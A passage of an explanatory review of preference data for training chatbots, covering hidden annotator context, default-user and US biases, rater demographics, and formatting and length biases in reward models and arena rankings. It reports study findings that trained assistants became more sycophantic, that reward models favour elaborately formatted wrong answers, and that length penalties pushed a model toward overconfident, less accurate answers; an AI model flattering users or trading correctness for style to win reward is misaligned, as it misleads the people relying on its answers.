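In the original data, the harmlessness annotators had mostly seen prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, so the models could infer from the prompt which instruction applied. To make this harder, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the opposite instruction. When it followed the same instruction as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment shows that DPL can detect a strong conflict that the prompt doesn't reveal. Real hidden context may have a weaker effect, and the prompt may partly reveal it.

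A developer can use the spread to make a reward model more cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. Using the first percentile of the ten-score version reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without this adjustment, both versions of DPL did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

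The same caution could favour plain text in the Markdown example, but only if enough raters see the raw symbols to reveal the spread in the formatted answer's scores. If every rater's screen renders Markdown, r² could be high even though 30% of users get answers they can barely read.

### What the spread can't explain

A predicted spread of scores, such as DPL's, can show that some context is missing but not which context. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates this with four simulated annotators who score answers differently. DPL detected that the scores were uncertain but couldn't separate the four sets of preferences. The paper's own method separated them by inferring a hidden variable that represents the annotator.

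In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved that anonymous votes reveal little when annotators have to pick a winner. A 50–50 split could mean that two groups have lasting opposite preferences, that everyone is choosing inconsistently, or that everyone considers the answers equal. A developer should respond differently to each, for example by giving different users different answers if the disagreement is lasting, or by collecting more votes if the variation is random.

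Asking an annotator the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from inconsistency. In the Markdown example, two randomly chosen users disagree 42% of the time. If they disagree because their screens differ, each user should give the same verdict when asked again. If instead every user has a 70% chance of picking the formatted answer, a user's two verdicts will also differ 42% of the time. Letting annotators decline to choose reveals ties. Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on simulated data, and their method measures the amount of lasting disagreement but not its cause.

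Asking each user the same question repeatedly can also recover average benefit, if each user's answers vary in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) proves that the number of repeats needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two models. One of the paper's algorithms needs only a constant number of repeats on average, however small Δ is.

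That requirement is less demanding than it might seem, but current data doesn't meet it. Aiyer and Shao note that the arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were mostly spread over different questions. Their proof also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful if the person remembers the first one. And if someone always rejects raw Markdown, repeated choices can't show whether it is a minor annoyance or makes the answer unreadable.

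## Which user do default answers suit best?

A model that has no information about the user still has to assume some level of expertise, a preferred style and often a country when it answers. The default user is the kind of user whom the resulting answer suits. The developer may not have chosen this user deliberately, so researchers usually have to infer who it is from the answers.

### Rating one answer for many possible users

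Malaviya and colleagues tested how well answers to prompts without user context suit users who differ in twelve attributes, including expertise, age, culture, income and gender. From a pool of 23,935 queries, GPT-4o picked those where an attribute would affect what a good answer looks like but the query gave no hint of it. It then answered up to 1,000 of these queries per attribute. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each answer's relevance from 1 to 5 for every kind of user on the list. For the antibiotics question, the same answer would get five ratings for expertise, one for each level from complete beginner to expert.

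On average, the answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also better suited Western cultural contexts, people with middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. Malaviya and colleagues call this a potential bias towards WEIRD users, a psychology term for people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The ratings directly support only "Western" and "rich", because the twelve attributes didn't include schooling, industrialisation or type of government.

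The expertise result is the most credible because technical language is visible in the text. The culture and income ratings relied on Gemini's assumptions about what, for example, a low-income reader would find relevant, so they may reflect stereotypes about such readers as much as the answers themselves.

People checked a small part of this by rating answers to 25 queries for each of three attributes. The correlation between their ratings and Gemini's was 0.651 for age, 0.531 for culture and 0.276 for income. If each query counts as one observation, the plausible range for the income correlation is about −0.1 to 0.6, so the income finding has almost no human support. The other two correlations are higher, but they only show that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together. That could happen even if people didn't rate the answers highest for Western users. Most participants in the paper's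 human studies also came from the US and UK, so few could judge from experience what suits anyone else. Malaviya and colleagues want stronger agreement between people and models before drawing a firm conclusion.

### The country behind the answer

Questions about laws and public services give a more direct test, because the answer shows which country it is for. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages, without naming a country. They collected the correct answers for 49 countries and regions. Some of those match the American answer by coincidence, so they measured the bias as

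US bias = share of responses containing the US answer − share expected from coincidence

In the 11 languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of responses on average, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence, a bias of 24 percentage points. Often the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one.

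The default also depends on the language of the question. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and in Chinese. When the system prompt told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used American rules and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules. All seven models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's chat model, showed this pattern. Without that instruction, responses to English prompts often compared several countries or stayed general, so 74.5% overstates how often an ordinary user gets American rules without asking for them.

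These results make it doubtful that a model has one default user. Tan and Lee (2025), in *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, looked for a default speaker instead. They had five small models speak as a character in 100 social scenarios, with and without labels such as "Buddhist" or "migrant worker", and reasoned that the labels that changed a reply least described the character the model was already voicing. The resulting profile is suspiciously complete: a middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born, white, atheist man with centrist views. A model that speaks like this man by default could still write answers that suit someone else.

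This profile may not hold for other models or tasks either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models' content moderation judgments with those of different demographic groups and found that the closest group varied by model. It was men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere for one small Llama model, and younger men from Arab cultures for a small Qwen model.

### Who rates and who votes

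Default answers probably best suit the people whose judgments train and rank the models. Public information about these people is patchy. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared the annotators behind HH-RLHF, PRISM and their own dataset, Community Alignment. PRISM links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, including a short statement of how they want AI to behave. Arena voters are the hardest to describe because they choose to take part and stay anonymous, as Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) point out in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Their alternative, HUMAINE, has quotas for age, ethnicity and politics.

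| Source | People | Countries | What is known about the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Not listed in the comparison | Not balanced by age, gender or ethnicity; English only |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | Skewed towards white, Western and English-speaking people; 1% of comparisons not in English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | 2,215 people in balanced subsets; 66% of comparisons not in English |
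| HUMAINE | 23,404 | US, UK | Quotas for 22 groups |
| Arena | Anonymous | Unknown | Self-selected |

PRISM is somewhat less broad than it seems, because 600 of its 1,500 participants belong to representative samples of the US and UK. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country dataset, criticises PRISM's Western skew and provides about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

HUMAINE shows that the mix of raters affects model rankings. Petrova and colleagues had participants talk to two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns, on a topic of their choice. Across 28 models, a model's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55, while in the UK it fell from second to tenth.

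Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied. But the groups had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone wouldn't make age matter about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. Older people may also have raised different topics, so the ranks may reflect what they asked about as well as what they like. Either way, an arena with mostly young voters would rank models that suit young people higher.

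### Separating the possible causes

These figures don't describe the people whose judgments trained GPT-4o, so they can't directly explain its default answers. Experiments that change one part of training at a time are more informative.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate answers to the same set of gender-related prompts, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 4.7 points. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than models trained on men's.

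Who does the rating therefore affects the model, though not by much here. Agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect, so knowing a rater's group does little to predict their ratings. Processing also mattered, since keeping every rating instead of the majority verdict reduced toxicity by about 53% more. That figure is relative, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps of 3 to 5 points.

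In another experiment, reported in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. They then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma version to words about relationships.

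The gap narrowed during the first third of training on about 77,000 labels and then stopped closing. The original models already differed in the same way before instruction tuning, so at least some of the difference comes from pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. In other runs, roughly 100,000 labels shrank the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either of them and Qwen. One-word answers about values are very different from a 500-word explanation of antibiotics, but the result still rules out the view that a reward model's preferences are just those of its raters.

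Later training can also strengthen a default. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found a stronger US bias afterwards. But within a single language, the tuned models spread their answers more evenly across countries. Instruction tuning usually combines example answers written to the developer's taste with preference labels, so this comparison can't show which caused these changes.

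Even raters from the right background don't help if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely between religious and secular answers, and between answers that stress self-expression and those that stress security. Nearly all the English answers from 21 models were secular and self-expressive, which matched 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, 60–80% of the time none of them leaned towards tradition, or none of them leaned towards security.

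To test how this affects training, they replaced the human raters with a model judge that always picked the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition. Training on PRISM's original answers barely moved the models towards that value. Training on four deliberately different answers to each prompt, all written by one model, produced models that beat their starting versions in around 70–90% of comparisons. The judge used the same criterion both times, so the lack of variety in the original answers had prevented learning. Recruiting more religious annotators would therefore achieve little if the candidate answers stayed the same.

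Some defaults are deliberate. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) collects system prompts, including one that asks for thorough responses to complex questions and concise ones to simple questions. Annotation rules can also shape defaults. The HelpSteer3 instructions penalise answers that an average adult would struggle with, which fits the finding that default answers suit people with a basic understanding. But that link is a guess, because none of these experiments changed the rules or measured which level of expertise the resulting answers suited.

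### The case for a single default

Most users don't describe themselves, so the model has to guess what level of answer they need. For the antibiotics question, a basic answer is a sensible default. An expert who gets it loses a few seconds and can ask for more, while a beginner who gets the expert's version may not understand enough to ask a useful follow-up. The best single answer for a mixed group can be one that few of its members would have chosen for themselves.

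The best experimental support comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two years after PRISM, the researchers invited 530 of its participants back to talk to four versions of the same kind of model without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had further training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third had training that also adapted it to the individual participant. The fourth received a description of the participant in its system prompt.

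| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a user description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled ratings produced about three-quarters of the improvement that individual training did. Improving the default helped more than personalising on top of it, and telling the model about the user made results worse.

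There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The typical PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons, which isn't much to learn a person's tastes from. The version with a user description also wrote the shortest answers, and Kirk and colleagues found that this explained most of its disadvantage in the rankings. Adjusting for length also shrank the pooled version's advantage a lot. Both of the newly trained versions were more sycophantic, meaning they flattered and agreed with users too readily, and participants rewarded this. A default that wins more votes therefore doesn't necessarily serve people better, and votes also don't measure how much each person gains.

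### Who loses by it

A default answer can aim for a level between beginner and expert, but there is no halfway point between American and Canadian tax law, so a default country is wrong for everyone who lives elsewhere. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models under-represented smaller countries that share a language with larger ones, such as Honduras and Bolivia in Spanish, Haiti and Mali in French, and New Zealand in English. Guessing the country from the user's language fails immigrants and international students in particular, since they often write in one country's language about another's rules.

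An answer can avoid this harm without knowing where the user lives. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the user's location or stating which country the answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer information-seeking questions, penalizes an answer that assumes American law or institutions when the query doesn't point to the US, unless the answer prominently says that the information is specific to the US.

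People who write less fluent English also get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency and tested 34 open models on a sample of 5,000. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror weak vocabulary and organisation. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small, though someone weak in several aspects would lose more. Some of the loss may also come from requests that became less clear in translation, since human checkers gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning.

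Default answers may also be too hard for readers with little schooling, even if they suit people with only a basic grasp of the topic. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) found that two models wrote medical explanations well above the reading level that public health bodies commonly recommend, which is that of 11- to 14-year-olds.

These users can't always fix the problem by describing themselves. When Malaviya and colleagues told GPT-4o which group it was writing for, its answers still suited some groups better than others, with larger differences for age and gender than for many other attributes. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that a Claude model answered less accurately when a biography described a less educated user, though GPT-4 showed no significant difference. Naming a demographic group can also mislead models used as judges. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*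 (2026), it brought judges closer to the groups they already matched best and further from the rest.

Default answers can also serve experts poorly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) asked six models for advice on quitting smoking on behalf of invented users, and self-described experts received fewer facts than novices. The two groups also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the reason. Still, a lung specialist who smokes might know that the drug varenicline exists without having looked into taking it, and would be better off not mentioning the job.

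## What do these labels teach about length and formatting?

Chatbots have a default format for their answers, as well as a default reader. Caoui (2025) found in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that the average arena answer grew from 563 tokens and about six bold passages in the summer of 2024 to 995 tokens and 18 bold passages between April and July 2025. The models on the site had changed in the meantime, so these figures alone don't show why answers grew. But experiments have traced a preference for formatting from preference labels to reward models, and then to assistants.

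### Formatting in the labels

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning and losing answers in four sets of labels. In about 50,000 arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. In AlpacaEval, a test where GPT-4 compares models' answers with a fixed rival's, winning answers averaged 325 words and losing answers 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text and lists, and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but people did not.

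Winning answers might contain more formatting just because better models use more of it. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and removed only that pattern. They paired each original with its edited version, making 200 pairs for each pattern. A judge unaffected by the pattern would pick the original half the time. The table shows how often each judge picked the original, counting ties as half.

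| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Four of the six open models picked the bold version more than 95% of the time. The other columns vary much more, so these models don't share a general preference for decorated text. FsfairX, for example, nearly always picked the version with bold text and the version without emojis.

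Those judges date from 2024 or earlier. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested somewhat newer judges on pairs of texts with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. The score is the share of pairs where the judge picked Markdown minus the share where it picked plain prose. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o.

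The same five judges differed on length. When one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, Llama and both Gemini models tended to pick the padded one. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one. All five usually picked the longer answer when the shorter one had been cut off. So it is no longer safe to assume that every model judge prefers longer answers, though a preference for Markdown is still common.

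A reward model's bias toward formatting is most clearly harmful when it outweighs correctness. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench, a test for reward models, measures this. Each correct and incorrect answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, while the incorrect answer has it in the hard pairs.

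Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, ran this test on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that had the best RewardBench score as of December 2025. It picked the correct answer in 92.8% of easy pairs. In hard pairs, where the wrong answer was presented more elaborately, it picked the correct answer 52.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

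### How a few labels become a habit

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference for formatted answers. They started from a dataset without bold text or lists and added pairs that differed only in formatting, always labelling the formatted answer as better. They trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Share of biased pairs added | Picks bold version | Picks list version |
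|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The bold and list results come from separate training runs. For lists, 0.14% of the data, at most 100 pairs, was enough to produce most of the effect.

The Bradley-Terry formula may explain why so few labels have such a large effect on how the model scores formatting. When two answers have the same content, accuracy and relevance can't account for the label, so training can reduce the penalty only by raising the score for formatting. The rest of the dataset contained no formatted answers that lost. In ordinary labels, the answers differ in many ways at once and some formatted answers lose, so a typical pair probably changes the formatting score less than one of these pairs did.

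Zhang and colleagues then used four reward models to train four versions of an assistant based on Llama 3. For each of about 59,000 prompts, the assistant wrote five answers, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the assistant to prefer the best over the worst. All four versions used more bold text and lists than the original assistant, even the one whose reward model was trained on data without any formatting.

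Online training made the formatting bias worse. In offline training, the assistant writes all its answers before training starts, while in online training it also writes new ones after each round for the reward model to rank. If the reward model prefers formatted answers in the first round, the next round contains more of them, and it can again prefer the most heavily formatted. In a comparison using a reward model with a planted bias towards both bold text and lists, an assistant was about as biased after one online round with 20,000 prompts as one trained offline on 60,000, and later rounds increased the bias further. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can add formatting more easily than it can improve what it says.

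Answers can grow longer without a planted bias. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model online with an existing reward model. Its answers grew from 274 words to 331, while Claude Sonnet 5's rating of their quality rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10.

### Taking style out of a ranking

A model can also climb an arena ranking by writing longer and more elaborate answers. In August 2024, the arena's operators introduced style control, which estimates how much style affects votes and removes that amount from each model's score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

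P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models. The z terms are the differences between their answers in length, headings, lists and bold text, and each γ is the average effect of one of those differences on votes. The regression estimates the strengths and the effects together, and the controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

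LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. It then puts all four differences on a common scale to make their effects comparable. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the analysis with terms for emojis and tone.

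| Feature | Effect, August 2024 | Effect, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | not included | −0.004 |

Length has the largest effect in both years. When two models are equally strong, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit advantage in headings raises it to just 50.6%.

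The formatting effects are small partly because the regression also includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the effects of formatting and length can't be cleanly separated using these votes.

Controlling for style changed some models' ranks a lot. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The new ranking may still not fully separate style from quality. LMSYS warns that the analysis is "still observational", and nobody randomly assigned lengths to answers. If a model works through a problem step by step, its answer may become both longer and more accurate, and the regression can then attribute to length some wins that were due to the reasoning. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure these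 effects properly. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, a rival arena also controls for length and Markdown, as well as loading time.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used a similar regression to correct a model judge's verdicts for length. Their formula predicts each verdict from the model being tested, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's.

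They tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After the correction, these became 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with the arena's ranking of models from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

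Arena voters also favour longer answers, so a closer match with their ranking doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias. More likely, GPT-4 favoured length more strongly than they do. If the judge wasn't given the request to be concise, which seems likely, it was penalising answers for following it.

### Is missing context the cause?

None of these studies varied what the judges knew about the user, so they can't show that missing context causes the preference for formatting. Several of their results point to other causes.

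Arena voters know why they are asking and what screen they are using, and they still choose longer answers on average. Preferring headings and lists may be reasonable in a chat window that renders Markdown. In *Generative UI* (2026), people preferred Markdown answers to plain text by 84% to 13.5% on information-seeking prompts.

Soumik reached a different view after two annotators chose Markdown only 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Soumik takes the gap as confirmation that the judges are biased and that Markdown has no real advantage in readability. Thirty pairs are weak evidence for those conclusions, since the 57% has a margin of error of up to 18 points. The two human results also needn't conflict, because Soumik's pairs had identical content, whereas separately written answers can differ in content as well as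 formatting. Still, there is no agreed human figure to compare the judges with.

The wording of the labelling task also matters. HelpSteer3's annotators were told to reward formatting that made an answer more readable, so a reward model that learns this from their labels has learned what the developer asked for. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately. Zhang and colleagues found weaker formatting preferences in the resulting labels, even though GPT-4 had been given no extra information about the user. They suggest that the separate scores drew attention away from format.

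Missing context also cannot excuse errors on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, because a false answer with tidy headings is worse for practically every reader than a true one in plain text.

Missing context does explain why the learned preference is the same in every setting. If the labels don't record whether people read the answers on a laptop or in a text message, a reward model can learn only the average preference, and it will apply that everywhere. *SteerRM* (2026) found evidence consistent with this inside reward models, identifying a feature that responds to the asterisks around bold text in a house advertisement just as it does in an interview announcement. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a later part of the network could still weigh the feature differently depending on the prompt.

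There is better evidence that people differ in ways the average does not show. Using arena votes, Caoui fitted a model that lets the value of each style feature vary by prompt and by voter. Tables helped most with information-seeking and practical advice, and did little or even hurt in writing tasks. The value of formatting varied more between voters than between prompts.

The estimates are a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, assuming that tastes follow a bell curve. For bold text, the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.68, which implies that about 44% of voters would prefer less of it on an average prompt. That share is 40% for tables, 47% for emojis and 26% for length. The near-zero effect for emojis in the arena's own regression may therefore come from opposite preferences cancelling out, as with verbosity in HelpSteer2.

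I would not lean on the exact percentages.

The estimates depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption, because the data has fewer than 1.5 votes per identified voter. They also can't separate lasting taste from circumstances. For example, a voter who seems to dislike tables may just be reading on a phone.

Tone shows the same pattern, since whether rudeness is a fault depends on what the user asked for. In the regression by Chen and colleagues, a very negative tone had almost no effect on average. But very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had typed requests such as "Roast me".

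Researchers could test the role of context directly by showing people the same pair of answers with different facts about the reader, recording those facts with the labels, and training one reward model with the facts and another without them. If missing context matters, the model trained with the facts should favour formatting only in some settings, while the other favours it everywhere.

### What debiasing removes

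Most attempts to fix the problem reduce how much formatting affects scores overall. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. The model is trained so that the sum of the two scores predicts the labels. An extra penalty pushes the quality score's correlation with the amount of formatting towards zero and the format score's correlation up. The developer then discards the format score and uses only the quality score.

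The correction largely achieved its aim of removing the formatting bias. An ordinary reward model picked the bold version 89% of the time and the list version 92.5%, while the corrected one picked them 50.5% and 53% of the time. The corrected model's accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved in every category. Deleting every pair with formatted answers also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the model less accurate.

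However, the team had removed the RewardBench pairs where only one answer contained bold text or a list. That makes sense for measuring other abilities, but it means the test doesn't measure whether the corrected model still recognises when a list is the better choice. A model with a correlation of zero could still favour lists for recipes and penalise them in condolence letters, but the penalty doesn't train it to do so.

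In the earlier invented example, Markdown gives 70% of users a benefit of 1 and does a harm of 5 to the other 30%, who see raw symbols.

| What the assistant does | Average benefit per user |
|---|---|
| Always uses Markdown | −0.8 |
| Uses it half the time, at random | −0.4 |
| Never uses it | 0 |
| Uses it only where it displays properly | +0.7 |

If a reward model has no preference about Markdown, the assistant's other habits determine whether it uses Markdown, and its result could fall anywhere in the first three rows. The assistant can reach the fourth row only with information about the user's screen. If every user's screen displays Markdown, removing the preference can do harm, because always using Markdown would gain 1 per user.

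Corrections to finished reward models face this trade-off in practice. Shinoda and colleagues applied three such corrections to the reward model FsfairX and compared them on RM-Bench. The first subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character. The second estimates how much scores typically rise with length and subtracts that. The third, their own, finds neurons whose activity tracks features such as length or bold text and holds that activity at a typical value.

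| Correction | Easy pairs (correct answer has more style) | Hard pairs (correct answer is plainer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Estimated length effect | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neuron adjustment | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Subtracting the estimated length effect nearly reversed the original results, and overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The model had been biased towards elaborate answers and was now biased against them. The neuron adjustment avoided this trade-off on this test mainly because it changed very little, though it raised a smaller model's accuracy on hard pairs by about two points.

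Assistants trained with corrected scores show the same ambiguity. Shinoda and colleagues added a length penalty to the smaller reward model and used that model to train Llama 3. The assistant's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether the assistant got better depends on whether its users wanted the extra text.

Liu and colleagues choose their corrections separately for each dataset. They tested five reward models on arena votes where the voter had picked the shorter answer and that answer had no more Markdown than the other. The reward models matched the voters' choices only 33% of the time, and 51% after the correction. Every pair in this test goes against the usual preference for longer answers, so the 33% is weak evidence of accuracy on arena votes in general. But these voters knew their own situations,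 and before the correction the reward models usually favored the answer the voters had rejected.

The method bases its corrections on how strongly the scores depend on features such as length, confidence and formatting, without using data on which answers people chose. It can adapt to a dataset where length has a large influence, but it can't determine whether that influence is good or bad for the users, and it applies the same correction to everyone in the dataset.

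Corrections don't always carry over to new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a length correction applied to an unfamiliar test raised the correlation between length and score from 0.37 to 0.44 in one reward model.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty did not raise confidence or lower accuracy. The researchers argue that length, confidence and similar features all correlate with quality and with each other, so when one stops earning reward, training pushes the assistant toward the others. None of the 30 published methods they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend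 measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained assistant's own answers, in addition to checking the reward model on a fixed test.

A few researchers let the value of style depend on the request. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) labels whether each query asks for a list, explicitly or by implication, so that a preference for lists counts differently when the user wanted one. *CoLD* (2025) describes a method called Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation, which separates a length score from a quality score and then recombines them in proportions that vary with the query. This could teach a reward model that a summary should be shorter than a tutorial. But the ten-year-old and the pharmacology student type the same six words when they ask the antibiotics question, so the method would give length the same weight for both.

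## Does it matter how the text is displayed to the rater?

People and models that judge the same answer often don't see the same thing. Here is a short answer to the antibiotics question, as a model would write it in Markdown:

    ## How antibiotics work

    - **Penicillin** stops bacteria from building cell walls.
    - **Tetracycline** stops them from making proteins.

    Antibiotics **do not** work against viruses.

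In a chat window that renders Markdown, the hash signs, hyphens and asterisks disappear. The reader sees a large heading, two bullet points that each begin with a drug name in bold, and a last sentence with "do not" in bold.

A human voter usually judges the formatted version, while a model judge or reward model reads the raw text, including the formatting marks. If a voter likes the bold drug names, a reward model can learn from the label that responses with asterisks tend to win, but it doesn't see the bold type that the voter liked.

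Showing voters rendered Markdown while the reward model gets the raw text does little harm when the rendering works. But if the model omits a closing asterisk, the voter may see stray marks in the middle of a sentence, while the reward model's input barely changes. A wide table can be clear on a laptop and almost unreadable on a phone, but the reward model gets the same characters in both cases.

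A model judge can be given screenshots as well as text. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), Claude 3.7 scored interfaces using both their code and screenshots of them. Showing a judge a chat answer as the user saw it would require knowing the user's program and screen size.

### A ranking from one chat window

The best evidence that display can affect a model's ranking comes from SEAL Showdown, which Scale AI launched in September 2025. It collects votes inside an application where people are already chatting with models of their choice.

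Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an application that occasionally offers users a comparison, which they can skip before seeing any answers. One answer comes from the model they have been talking to and the other from another model. Both stream in at the same time, without the models' names. The user chooses left, right, both good or both bad, and the conversation continues from the winning answer. These voters therefore know their own purpose and have read the earlier conversation, but they all read the answers in an application that renders Markdown.

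The voters are contributors to Scale AI in more than 100 countries. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), they aren't paid to take part but get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. About 32% of users were in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe. Their median age was 31, and 7.4% were 55 or older. English accounted for 65% of prompts.

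Scale AI reports that 88.6% of users have a college degree, but that figure includes students who haven't finished. Likewise, the 56.6% with an "advanced or professional degree" include people who have a bachelor's degree and a professional job. Scale AI assigned these categories from people's résumés.

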